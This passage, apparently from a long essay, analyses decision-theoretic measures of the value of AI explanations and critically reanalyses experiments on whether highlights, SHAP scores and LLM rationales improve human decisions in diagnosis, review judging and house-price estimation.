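$$\Delta = R(X) - R(\varnothing)$$

In the small case, this is 0.80 − 0.60 = 0.20. The explanation does not appear in the formula, so LIME scores, SHAP scores, counterfactuals and even a list of random words all have the same theoretic value for the same task. This is because the redundancy result makes R(X) the upper limit for any explanation.

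Guo and colleagues consider this an advantage, because researchers can rule out a task before designing an explanation for it. If the disease had a probability of 0.4 regardless of the findings, the theoretic value would be zero, and no explanation could help a physician do better than answering "no disease" for everyone.

To compare explanations, they split the theoretic value in two:

$$R(X) - R(\varnothing) = \big[R(Z) - R(\varnothing)\big] + \big[R(X) - R(Z)\big]$$

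The first bracket is the value an ideal agent could gain from the explanation alone. The second is the *contextual value*, which she can get only from the features. In the small case, R(Z) is 0.70, so each bracket equals 0.10.

An explanation with a larger own part is not necessarily more helpful, as Guo and colleagues warn. A program that printed the patient's record again would have an own part of 0.20, but a physician who overlooked x2 in the original could easily overlook it in the copy. A fixed reminder to check x2 has an own part of zero because it is the same for every patient, but for the physician who notices only x1, it could raise the score from 0.70 to 0.80.

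### What people's decisions already contain

For the second calculation, researchers record the decisions people make without the explanation, written A^H. They then ask how well an ideal agent would do if she saw only those decisions. The *complementary value* is what the features would add:

$$\Delta_{\text{compl}} = R(X) - R(A^H)$$

The physician who notices only x1 answers "disease" whenever x1 is present. An ideal agent can infer x1 from her answers and score 0.70, so the complementary value is 0.10.

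The 2025 version of the paper gives an example using house prices in Ames, Iowa. Three features (year of construction, number of bedrooms and exterior material) reduced the ideal agent's average error by 24.2 percentage points when she had no other information, but by only 9 points when she already had estimates that stood in for human judgments. Those estimates came from a linear model that Guo and colleagues had fitted to sale prices. The 9 points therefore measure the value of what a weighted sum of the features leaves out, which may differ from what people overlook.

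This calculation assumes that any information people use will show up in their decisions. But people can know things that their decisions don't reflect. The misoptimizing agent knows the exact probability of disease for every patient, but at a temperature of 0.5 her decisions are so erratic that an ideal agent who saw only those decisions would score 0.671. The complementary value is 0.129, and all of it comes from information she already has.

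Complementary value can also understate how much a person could gain. Suppose someone gives the worse diagnosis to every patient and scores 0.20. An ideal agent could reverse her answers and score 0.80, so the complementary value is zero, even though she has more to gain than anyone else in the small case. A low complementary value is therefore a poor reason to cancel an experiment unless people are already making reasonable use of what they know.

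The complementary value also does not depend on the explanation. It is 0.10 for the physician who notices only x2, even though naming the most important finding does not help her. The difference R(A^H, Z) − R(A^H) instead measures what an explanation could supply directly. It is 0.10 for the physician who notices only x1 and zero for the one who notices only x2.

### What people gain in practice

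The *behavioural value* is the difference between people's average score with the explanation, B, and their average score without it:

$$\Delta_{\text{behav}} = B - B_{\neg Z}$$

Researchers estimate an explanation's potential value by showing it to a randomly chosen group and comparing that group's decisions with those of people who don't see it. Both groups see the features and the prediction.

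| Physician | Score without explanation | Complementary value | Score with explanation | Behavioural value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| notices x1, interprets the explanation as a Bayesian | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.80 | +0.10 |
| notices x1, accepts any relevant explanation | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.60 | −0.10 |
| notices x2, interprets the explanation as a Bayesian | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0 |

All three have the same theoretic and complementary values, so nobody could have predicted the results from either one. Guo and colleagues point out that the behavioural value can even exceed the theoretic value when people without the explanation do worse than the baseline. This is possible because the ceiling applies only to a person's final score. If an explanation corrected the person who always gives the worse diagnosis, her score would rise by 0.60, three times the theoretic value.

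### Estimating the benchmark from real cases

The small example has only four kinds of patient, so anyone with enough records could count how many of each kind have the disease. But no two X-rays are identical. If every image counts as a separate signal, the data contain only one patient per signal. The estimated probability of disease is then always 0 or 1, and the ideal agent appears to diagnose everyone perfectly.

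Guo and colleagues avoided this by using a program to sort similar images into groups. They used one part of the data to find the best action for each group, then scored those actions on the rest. They tried between 10 and 100 groups. Among the groupings that scored nearly the same on both parts, they chose the one with the highest score on the second part. They also excluded any grouping that made the explanation look more informative than the features, since the redundancy result rules that out.

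The estimate depends on the choice of groups. In the small case, grouping patients by the *number* of findings loses no information relevant to the diagnosis, so the benchmark stays at 0.80. Grouping them by whether they have *any* finding lowers the benchmark to 0.60 and the theoretic value to zero. The estimated benchmark may therefore be too low, so people who see the original images could beat it.

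In the 2025 version, Guo and colleagues recommended also showing the grouped signals to the experiment's participants. This would keep the comparison fair, but we would learn little about physicians, who look at whole X-rays. Guo and colleagues acknowledged that even a composite image for each group would not be enough if the model and the explanation still used the original images.

In the paper with the umbrella example, Guo and colleagues use another method. They train one predictive model on people's decisions alone and another on the decisions and the features together. They then choose the best action under each model's probabilities and take the difference in average score as their estimate of the potential value. This estimate depends on how well the models predict, so they advise checking the models on new data and comparing results from several kinds of model.

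### The chest X-ray example

Guo and colleagues demonstrated the grouping method on chest X-rays from MIMIC, a set of hospital record databases. The state was whether the patient had cardiac dysfunction, which they determined from two blood tests with age-dependent cut-offs. They reused the decision from their biopsy example, in which finding disease is worth 1, and set the value of leaving the patient alone to 0.5.

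The theoretic value was about 0.12, or roughly a quarter of the baseline. With this utility function, someone who knew for certain which patients were ill could score at most 0.25 above the baseline, and would reach that maximum only if half the patients were ill. The X-rays therefore provided about half or more of the gain possible from a perfect diagnosis.

The "human" biopsy decisions here came from a rule-based classifier, not from physicians. The classifier used eight findings from radiologists' reports, such as an enlarged heart or fluid in the lungs. The radiologists had not written the reports to predict blood test results, and they did not know about the 0.5. A complementary value based on these decisions would include whatever the rule failed to extract from the reports, along with anything the radiologists had missed in the images.

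### Choosing a utility function

The ideal agent orders a biopsy when the probability of disease exceeds the value of leaving the patient alone. The 0.5 used for that value was arbitrary, and a different number can change the result completely. The table shows how much each signal would add to the agent's score in the small case.

| Value of leaving the patient alone | Prediction | Report on x2 only | Explanation | Features |
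|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.0125 | 0 | 0.0125 | 0.0125 |
| 0.35 | 0.0625 | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.0875 |
| 0.50 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| 0.70 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.05 |

The last column is the theoretic value. The explanation supplies all of it in the first row and none of it in the last. The split between the explanation's own part and the contextual value therefore depends on the decision. It is equal for the diagnosis with its threshold of one half, but different for other decisions about the same patients.

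If researchers do not know the right utility function, Guo and colleagues suggest checking many at once. This is easier when the state has only two possible values. The ideal agent's expected utility is then a convex function of the probability of disease, and any convex function is a sum of simple ones that are straight except for a single bend. Each bend corresponds to a choice between two actions with its own threshold, like a row of the table. So if one signal does at least as well as another at every threshold, it does at least as well for *every* utility function.

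The explanation is at least as good as the report on x2 at every threshold, including those not in the table. With real data, researchers can test only a grid of thresholds, and small differences may be due to chance.

A more basic objection is that some decisions have no utility function that people agree on, or no past data that are a reliable guide. In the 2025 version, Guo and colleagues discussed the example of choosing which "disruptive" start-up to invest in, where a company may succeed because it is unlike earlier ones. They agreed that decision theory may be poorly suited to such choices, and that explanations may play quite different roles in them.

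Checking many utility functions helps when people agree on what the state is but not on how bad each mistake would be. It doesn't help when they disagree about the state, such as what would make a refusal of bail *fair*, or when the information model changes. If the probability of disease with both findings were 0.4 at another hospital instead of 0.9, "no disease" would be the best diagnosis for every patient there, and the theoretic value for the diagnosis would fall from 0.20 to zero. An estimate made at the first hospital would not reveal this drop.

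### When people know things outside the record

The complementary value had a different formula in the 2025 version:

$$R(A^H, X) - R(A^H)$$

Here the ideal agent has both the human decisions and the features, whereas in the revision she has only the features. The two formulas give the same result if people base their decisions entirely on X and the prediction, because the decisions then add no information to X. In the revision, X includes everything the person can observe, so in theory the results are the same. In practice they can differ, because researchers have only the recorded features, and a physician's decision may also reflect something learned from talking to the patient.

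Suppose that in the small case she ignores the record and relies on an interview, which gives the correct diagnosis for 80% of sick patients and 80% of healthy ones, regardless of their findings. Her decisions are then worth 0.80 to the ideal agent, the same as the features. The revised formula gives 0.80 − 0.80 = 0, as if she had nothing to gain from the record.

But an agent with both sources would follow the record for patients with neither or both findings, where it is right 90% of the time, and the interview for the rest. She would score 0.85, so the original formula gives 0.05. If the interview were right for 85% of patients, the revised formula would give −0.05 and the original 0.025. By Good's theorem, the original formula can never give a negative number. Guo and colleagues use it in the paper with the umbrella example, and it is safer whenever X might be incomplete.

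Private knowledge also affects the theoretic value. A physician who used both the interview and the record would score 0.85, so the benchmark of 0.80 would no longer be an upper bound. Her diagnoses made without the explanation can reveal this problem. If, among patients with the same recorded features, the disease is more common in those she diagnoses with it, she must be using information that the record lacks. For X-rays the test is only approximate, because researchers have to compare similar images instead of identical ones, and she may just be seeing differences between those images.

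Using chest X-ray data and five image models, Guo and colleagues found that each model's predictions added information to the radiologists' reports, and vice versa. The reports may have added information because the models missed details that were visible in the images, so this result does not prove that the radiologists knew something outside the images.

### Highlighted words in hotel reviews

Guo and colleagues also applied their measures to two older experiments. One was Lai and Tan's study, in which people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. The classifier correctly classified 87% of the 320 test reviews, while people without help were right 51.1% of the time, little better than chance. Each condition had 80 participants, who each judged 20 reviews and earned a bonus for every correct answer.

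People who saw the classifier's prediction were right 61.9% of the time. In the reanalysis, adding a heatmap of the ten most important words raised accuracy by 10 percentage points, and adding two similar reviews raised it by 8. In another condition, Lai and Tan highlighted the same number of words at random, which raised accuracy by 7 points.

The choice of highlighted words accounts for only about 0.03 of the 0.10 gain. Random highlights should have been much less useful if the heatmap helped mainly by drawing attention to informative words. Most of the gain must therefore have another source, and the prediction is an obvious candidate. The classifier was far more accurate than the participants, so following it more often would have improved their accuracy regardless of what they understood.

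Participants did follow the prediction more often with the heatmap, matching it 78.7% of the time, compared with 73.4% with random highlights. If they had followed it in a randomly chosen share of cases and otherwise done as well as people without help, these match rates would have made them right 71.5% of the time with the heatmap and 67.6% with random highlights. The actual figures were 72.5% and about 69%, so more frequent following is enough to explain the whole difference in accuracy between the heatmap and random highlights.

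The overall figures also let us work out roughly how people treated right and wrong predictions:

| Highlights | Right predictions accepted | Wrong predictions accepted |
|---|---|---|
| ten most important words | 79% | 74% |
| random words | 74% | 67% |

With the heatmap, people accepted more of the right predictions, but also more of the wrong ones. If the heatmap had helped them use information in the text, we would expect them to accept more right predictions without accepting more wrong ones. Lai and Tan tested whether people accepted right predictions more often than wrong ones, and found a statistically significant difference with random highlights but not with the heatmap. They still conclude from the higher agreement with the predictions that people can interpret valuable information in the heatmap. But sensible highlights may just be more persuasive than random ones.

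Other conditions also suggest that people responded to the mere presence of extra detail. A statement that the classifier was about 87% accurate raised people's accuracy to 74.6% without any explanation. Even a false statement that it was 50% accurate made them follow its predictions more than they did when shown the predictions alone. This effect largely disappeared when the statement also included that the classifier was right "5 out of 10 times".

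The best evidence that explanations unlock information comes from people who saw highlights without a prediction, since they had no prediction to follow. They did slightly but significantly better than people with no help, and significantly worse than people who saw only the prediction. Lai and Tan suspect that the improvement came from three practice reviews with the correct answers. One participant noticed that the fake practice reviews had the most highlighted uses of "my" and "I", and later looked for the same pattern. This participant was using information in the text, but had to know something about what the highlights meant.

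The random highlights may have unlocked some information too, perhaps by making people read more carefully. The experiment can't rule this out, so the unlocked information could exceed 0.03. But the data can be explained without a higher value, and persuasion could account for even the 0.03.

### Explanations when the AI is no better than people

In the second experiment, following the AI was much less profitable. Bansal and colleagues chose 50 beer reviews and 50 book reviews on which an AI was right 84% of the time, close to the 87% and 85% that people had achieved in pilot studies. About 100 people in each condition judged whether reviews were positive or negative, and they learned after each one whether they had been right. They could earn a larger bonus for exceeding 90%, so copying the AI was not enough to earn it.

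Everyone who had the AI's help saw its recommendation and confidence, which give direct information about the state. Some also saw highlighted words supporting the recommendation, and others saw highlighted words supporting each of the two answers. A third, "adaptive" version highlighted words for both answers only when the AI's confidence was below its median. For comparison, one of the researchers picked out the most convincing phrases by hand.

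Guo and colleagues found behavioural values close to zero for all of these explanations. In the original results for beer reviews, people were right 82% of the time alone, 89% with the AI's confidence, and 88% when they also saw highlights for its recommendation, with no significant difference between the last two. Accuracy could still have been higher, because Bansal and colleagues had selected reviews with a clear sentiment, nearly all of which a careful reader could have got right.

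The average combines two opposite effects. For beer reviews, highlights for the recommended answer improved accuracy when the AI was right and reduced it when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues found the same pattern for law school test questions, but for book reviews, the highlights raised accuracy by about 5% when the AI was wrong. They suggest that most people could easily see the AI's mistakes on these reviews and learned to rely on it less.

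Participants' opinions did not reliably indicate the behavioural value. For beer reviews, 70% found the AI helpful when it came with the hand-picked adaptive highlights, compared with 57% when it showed only its confidence, but their decisions were no better with the highlights than with confidence alone.

The two experiments used different tasks and explanations, but differences in how much more accurate the AI was than people may be enough to explain why only one found a benefit. The hotel-review AI was 36 percentage points more accurate than people working alone, while the beer-review AI was 2 points more accurate. If an explanation led people to follow the AI in another 10% of cases, chosen at random, their accuracy would rise by 3.6 points on the hotel reviews and 0.2 points on the beer reviews, whatever the explanation contained.

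## Do explanations improve decisions in experiments?

Guo and colleagues reanalysed two experiments. One showed a gain that persuasion could explain, and the other showed almost no gain. Many other researchers have run similar experiments, and a meta-analysis can average their results.

### Averages over many experiments

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) collects experiments from 2020 to mid-2023 that reported the performance of people alone, an AI alone, and people with the AI's help. It expresses each result as Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of individual scores, with a correction for small samples. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

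On average, people with an AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23). Explanations made almost no difference to either figure:

| | Effect sizes | Compared with people alone | Compared with the better of people and AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI with explanation | 142 | 0.62 | −0.25 |
| AI without explanation | 228 | 0.65 | −0.21 |

This meta-analysis covers 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments in 74 papers, and 38% of the effect sizes involved explanations. Guo and colleagues incorrectly describe it as covering 370 studies, roughly half of which provided explanations.

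The table does not give the behavioural value of an explanation, because it never compares people who saw a prediction with an explanation to people who saw the same prediction alone. The experiments in one row also often used different tasks and AIs from those in the other. If researchers tended to add explanations to harder tasks, for example, a real benefit might not show up in the averages.

The estimates are also imprecise. For the comparison with people alone, the 95% confidence intervals are 0.51 to 0.73 with explanations and 0.52 to 0.78 without, so the analysis could have missed an increase or decrease of 0.1 due to explanations. Vaccaro and her co-authors suggest that researchers put less emphasis on explanations. Their data make a large general benefit unlikely, but a modest one, or a large one for certain tasks, is still possible.

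Whether the person or the AI was better at the task mattered much more. People using an AI that was better than them alone did worse than the AI by 0.54, while people who were better than the AI alone improved by 0.46 when they used it. Someone who follows an AI in randomly chosen cases can't outperform both the AI and themselves alone, so people who were good at the task seem to have had some idea of when to follow it.

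*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), a later meta-analysis by the same researchers, covers only generative AI and is updated automatically by AI agents. Its October 2026 results combine 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. As before, people working with AI did better on average than people alone (effect size 0.53) but worse than whichever of the person or the AI did better alone (−0.35). This time, however, people improved more over working alone when the AI provided an explanation (p = 0.002).

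The two results do not necessarily conflict, because the newer analysis excludes experiments with simple predictive models, which are the subject of much of the research on LIME and SHAP. A chatbot's explanation can also teach people facts or methods they did not know, so it may provide much of the help they get. Vaccaro and colleagues tested each characteristic of the experiments separately, without correcting for the number of tests. They found, for example, that crowdworkers gained less from AI than other participants did. If experiments with explanations recruited fewer crowdworkers, the analysis would attribute that difference to the explanations.

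### A null result and a positive one

*Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues, 2021) reports a randomised experiment with 300 online workers. Half judged from census records whether a person had a high income, and half judged whether a defendant would reoffend, using data from a risk-scoring system called COMPAS. For each task, 50 people worked alone, 50 saw an AI's prediction, and 50 saw the prediction with an explanation. After some practice, each participant judged 50 cases and learned after each one whether they had been right.

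The explanations came from anchor LIME, a successor to LIME that gives a rule instead of weights. For example, a rule might be that the model almost always predicts a high income for people who are married and have a degree, whatever their other attributes.

On the income task, people who saw the prediction, with or without an explanation, were more accurate than those who worked alone. Adding the explanation made no significant difference (p = 0.28). On the reoffending task, the three groups did not differ significantly. Alufaisan and colleagues point out that without the group that saw only predictions, they could have wrongly credited the explanations with the improvement on the income task.

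The participants had room to improve their accuracy. The AI was right about 84% of the time on incomes and 69% on reoffending, compared with 50% for guessing. Since it used the recorded features, an ideal agent with those features would do at least as well. People working alone scored 63.7% on reoffending, at least 5 points below the ideal agent. Of the 200 people who saw predictions, only 14 were more accurate than the AI, one of them judging incomes, and nearly all the others could have done better by copying it.

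An anchor rule may not have been the right kind of help, though. It shows which attributes were enough for the prediction but not how often such predictions are right, and someone who believes that degrees raise incomes will find the rule plausible whether the prediction is right or wrong. Participants also received a flat $4 and took no longer to answer when they were shown an explanation, so many may have barely looked at it.

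The experiment could also have missed a modest benefit. If scores varied as much in every group as they did among people who judged reoffending on their own, the margin of error for comparing two groups of 50 would be nearly 4 percentage points in either direction.

*Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024) found larger gains among people doing their own jobs. At a Siemens factory in Switzerland, workers inspected 200 images of circuit boards, 28 of which had defects. In a second experiment, radiologists looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays, seven of which showed at least one. The workers made 9,600 assessments and the radiologists made 5,650, which corresponds to 48 workers and 113 radiologists.

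The researchers showed every participant a score from 0 to 100 and said that a score below 90 suggested a defect or lesion. A random half also saw a heatmap of the suspicious areas. The researchers measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of defective items people caught and the share of faultless items they passed. The heatmap raised balanced accuracy by 7.7 percentage points in the factory (95% confidence interval 3.3 to 12.0) and by 4.7 points among the radiologists (1.1 to 8.3).

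Each defective board accounts for 1.8 points of a worker's balanced accuracy, and each X-ray with a lesion for 7.1 points of a radiologist's. If false alarms stayed the same, the heatmap helped workers catch about four more of the 28 defects on average, and radiologists about two thirds of a lesion more out of seven.

Here, too, the information was on the screen, but the factory workers had only about ten seconds per image to find it. A defect such as a missing component is easy to recognise once someone looks in the right place, so a heatmap could save most of the search. Senoner and colleagues note that the heatmap contains no more information than the score "from an AI perspective". But for a worker who would otherwise have missed the defect, it works much like the highlighted paths in the maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues.

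Persuasion could also explain at least the factory result. With the cut-off of 90, the AI alone had a balanced accuracy of 95.6%. Since nobody can score above 100%, a gain of 7.7 points means workers without the heatmap averaged at most 92.3%. They would have done better by rejecting every board with a score below 90 and accepting the rest, without looking at the boards. If the heatmap made them take the score more seriously, it would have helped even if it had highlighted the wrong place.

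The accuracy figures imply that the AI was wrong about only five of the 200 boards and five of the 50 X-rays, so people had few errors to correct. A group with misplaced heatmaps would have shown how much the heatmaps' location mattered, and a group with no AI would have shown how much the score contributed.

### Prediction first, explanation second

In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of an AI's answer from the effect of an explanation by showing them one at a time. They gave 27 students visual puzzles in which a grid of shapes follows hidden rules and one panel is missing. The students chose an answer, saw the AI's answer and could revise their own, then saw an explanation and could revise their answer again. The explanation was either a written rationale from the language model Claude 3.7 Sonnet or a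 heatmap from a neural network.

| Stage | Correct answers | Confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| alone | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| after the prediction | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| after the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

The prediction accounted for all of the improvement in accuracy, and the explanation raised only confidence. An ideal agent could solve every puzzle from the panels alone, so the panels contained much information that the students had not used, and the explanations did not help them use it. But the fixed order may have limited the explanations' effect, because the students had already decided how to respond to the AI's answer before they saw the explanation.

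Cohen and colleagues then compared separate groups of 20 people on ten puzzles. People working alone were right 24.6% of the time, and the groups with AI help were right between 53.5% and 60.5% of the time. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups that saw a written explanation, a heatmap, probabilities for each answer or only the prediction.

The results were quite different for ten logic questions from the American law school admission test. Four groups of 20 people saw answers from ChatGPT-5, which was right on six questions and wrong on four:

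| Shown with the prediction | Accepted right predictions | Corrected wrong predictions | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| ChatGPT-5's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| an expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| a probability for each answer | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

People who saw ChatGPT-5's explanations accepted more of its right answers and corrected more of its wrong ones. They were right more often than ChatGPT-5 itself, which scored 60%. Persuasion can't account for this result, because people who merely followed the AI more often would have corrected fewer of its mistakes. Readers can compare an explanation of a verbal argument with the passage line by line, which they can't do with a rationale for a visual puzzle, and this may have helped them see where the reasoning failed.

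The evidence about corrected mistakes is thin, however. Each group made only 80 decisions about wrong predictions. The group with ChatGPT-5's explanations got 38 right, and the group without them got 22 right. Everyone who received explanations read the same four for wrong answers, so one or two with obvious flaws could account for the difference. The paper also reports identical test statistics for the difference in corrected mistakes and the difference in overall accuracy, so one of them is probably a copying error. Bansal and colleagues had earlier found that explanations lowered accuracy on similar questions when the AI was wrong.

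A larger experiment with a language model found no benefit from explanations (*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, 2026). Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues asked 320 people to judge incomes from census records or predict whether students would pass a course. GPT-4o's predictions were right in roughly 67% to 76% of cases. One group saw only these predictions, and three others also saw a short written explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. The explanation appeared word by word, and participants could answer only once it was complete, which made it harder to skip than the anchor rules.

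Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups (p = 0.44). Neutral explanations made people follow GPT-4o significantly more often than predictions alone did. In an exploratory analysis, Marusich and colleagues found that following rose at least as much for wrong predictions as for right ones. They also cite a 2022 meta-analysis by Schemmer and colleagues, which found that explanations based on features or rules often add nothing to predictions alone.

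GPT-4o's explanations covered facts that participants could easily find in a short table, such as a student's absences and hours of study. Judging how much each fact matters is harder, and an argument for one particular answer is an unreliable guide to that.

### Measuring what people's decisions lack

None of these explanations accounted for what information the reader had already used. The physician who already notices x1 gains nothing from an explanation that highlights it. In the paper that uses the umbrella example, presented at the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations, Guo and colleagues try to direct people's attention to information their decisions are missing.

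They use the original formula for the complementary value, with any signal V in place of the features, and call the result the *agent-complementary information value*, or ACIV:

$$\text{ACIV}(V) = R(A^H, V) - R(A^H)$$

Guo and colleagues applied it to an earlier experiment in which 5,524 people judged whether videos were genuine or AI-generated, first alone and then with an AI's prediction. An ideal agent would gain about 15% of the value of all the available information from people's first judgements alone, 65% from the AI's predictions alone, and only about 30% from people's revised judgements alone. Knowing whether a face in the video flickered would add more to people's judgements than to the AI's predictions, so people had used this clue less than the AI had. Seeing the predictions barely changed how much most visual clues would add to people's judgements, which suggests that people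 adjusted their answers without looking at the videos in a new way.

A high ACIV shows only that people could gain from a signal. In data on four other tasks, the AI's advice reduced people's squared error by 12% to 37% of the advice's ACIV. Guo and colleagues write that ACIV predicts the improvement across these tasks, but people improved more on the task with the lowest ACIV than on the task with the second lowest.

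### From an average to a single case

To explain a single prediction, Guo and colleagues need the value of one particular value of the signal. They call this the *instance-level* information value, or ILIV. Let v be the signal's actual value and v′ the value that the ideal agent is told, which may be wrong. If a\* is her best action given what she has been told, then

$$\text{ILIV}_v(v') = \mathbb{E}\left[u(a^*(v', A^H), S) \mid V = v\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[u(a^*(A^H), S) \mid V = v\right]$$

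The first term is her expected score when she acts on v′ and people's decisions, and the second is her expected score when she has only the decisions. Both are averages over the cases where the signal is really v.

In the small case, the crude model's predictions add nothing to the decisions of the physician who notices only x1, so suppose instead that a better model gives the correct probability of disease, which is 0.3 for patients with exactly one finding. From the physician's decisions alone, the ideal agent would answer "disease" for patients with only x1 and "no disease" for those with only x2, and be right for 50% of them. If the agent also knows that the prediction is 0.3, she answers "no disease" for all of them and is right for 70%, so the ILIV is 0.2. For predictions of 0.1 and 0.9, the ILIV is zero, because the decisions already lead her to the best diagnosis. Half of all patients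 have exactly one finding, so the ACIV, which is the average ILIV, is 0.10.

ILIV-SHAP divides this value among the features, just as SHAP divides a prediction. As each feature becomes known, it averages the model's predictions over cases that share the known features, then calculates the ILIV for an agent who takes that average for the model's actual prediction.

For a patient with x1 alone, the steps are as follows, if the agent has no prediction at the start and reads each provisional number as the probability of disease:

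| Known features | Provisional prediction | Agent's answer | Share correct | ILIV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | none | same as the physician's | 0.5 | 0 |
| x1 is present | 0.6 | disease | 0.3 | −0.2 |
| x2 is absent | 0.2 | no disease | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| both of these | 0.3 | no disease | 0.7 | 0.2 |

If x1 becomes known first, it changes the ILIV by −0.2, and if it becomes known second, it changes nothing, so its score is the average, −0.1. For x2 the changes are 0.2 and 0.4, so its score is 0.3. The scores add up to 0.2, the ILIV of the full prediction. A highlight on x2 would therefore draw the physician's attention to the finding she had overlooked and correct her diagnosis.

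But for a patient with x2 alone, the scores are reversed. The explanation highlights x1, whose absence the physician has already noticed, and her diagnosis of "no disease" was already the better one. The calculation averages over all patients with a prediction of 0.3, so it can't identify which of them she would get wrong. ILIV-SHAP shows which features make the *prediction* more useful than people's decisions alone, and these are not always the features a particular person has missed.

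### The house-price experiment

Guo and colleagues tested ILIV-SHAP with 421 people recruited online. Each participant estimated the sale prices of 12 houses in Ames, Iowa, from six features, then revised each estimate after seeing an AI's prediction. Participants earned a bonus for accuracy.

The researchers made two of the features hard to interpret by renaming the year of remodelling "Feature X" and the rating of the house's materials "Feature Y", and changing their scales. One model, AI1, used all six features, while AI2 used only the four that participants could understand. Noise in AI1's data kept the two models about equally accurate, with average errors of 14.3% and 14.5%, but AI1's predictions could add more to people's own estimates. Its ACIV was 4.6 percentage points of error, compared with 2.0 for AI2.

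With each model, some participants saw only the prediction, some also saw SHAP scores, and some saw the SHAP scores with highlights chosen by ILIV-SHAP. Guo and colleagues calculated the highlights using price estimates they had collected from other people. They highlighted a feature if its ILIV-SHAP score was worth at least 25 cents of bonus, and told participants in a note that the model got "human-complementary information" from the highlighted features.

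The table shows how much the average percentage error fell between the two estimates, in percentage points:

| Shown with the prediction | AI1 | AI2 |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 5.96 | 6.33 |
| SHAP scores | 5.88 | 6.22 |
| SHAP scores and ILIV-SHAP highlights | 6.94 | 5.31 |

With AI1, the highlights added 1.06 points to the improvement people achieved with SHAP scores alone (p = 0.002). This is the paper's main result. As in the other experiments, most of the improvement came with the prediction, and ordinary SHAP scores added nothing.

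With AI2, people improved 0.91 points less when they saw the highlights than when they saw SHAP scores alone, and 1.02 points less than when they saw no explanation. The paper's summary omits this result. Averaged over the two models, the three rows are nearly equal.

ACIV also did not predict which model would help more. The overall difference between AI1 and AI2 was not significant (p = 0.555), and without the highlights, the model with the lower ACIV helped slightly more.

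The design rules out some explanations for the gain with AI1. The groups saw the same model's predictions, and both SHAP groups saw the SHAP scores, so neither a more accurate AI nor access to the scores can be the reason. If highlights of any kind had made people more careful or more willing to follow a good model, they should have helped with AI2 as well. People also did not copy AI1 more. Their final estimates differed from its predictions by an average of 30% of the sale price with the highlights, compared with 21% with SHAP scores alone, though a few extreme estimates strongly affect these averages. The groups also spent similar amounts of time on the task.

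Even so, the experiment doesn't show that the highlights helped people use the information in the features. To do that, people have to be able to interpret the features, and the researchers deliberately prevented this for the two that set AI1 apart. A participant who sees "Feature Y: 100" highlighted can't use it to reassess the house, but she can conclude that the model draws on information she lacks. People may therefore have used the highlights to judge when to trust the model, as they would use a reliability estimate.

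The highlights may even have contained information about the sale price. The published algorithm for ILIV uses the true states of past cases with the same prediction, and few houses have exactly the same predicted price. If the researchers included the displayed house in these calculations, its own sale price helped determine the highlights. The redundancy result would then not apply, and even an ideal agent could learn from the highlights. In describing the highlights, the researchers don't say whether they left the displayed house out.

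The results are also less certain than they appear. The reported p-values match a calculation that treats a participant's 12 houses as independent observations. But some people revise their estimates much more than others, so results from the same person are probably correlated. A correlation of only 0.1 would raise the p-value for the comparison with SHAP from 0.002 to about 0.07. By the original method, the evidence for a loss with AI2 compared with no explanation is almost as strong as the evidence for the corresponding gain with AI1.

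The regression raises a more serious doubt. The printed equation has terms for the model, the explanation and their combination, and a separate term for whether the estimate came before or after the prediction, but no term that allows the change between the two estimates to differ from group to group. If Guo and colleagues used this equation, a group could show a larger "reduction" because its errors were larger both before and after people saw the prediction. For example, if the prediction reduced everyone's errors by the same proportion, a group whose errors were 18% larger throughout would show a reduction of 6.94 points where another group showed 5.88, even though its final estimates were worse. The highlights group's greater distance from AI1's predictions is consistent with this. Guo and colleagues have published their data, so anyone can check by comparing each group's actual errors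 before and after the prediction.
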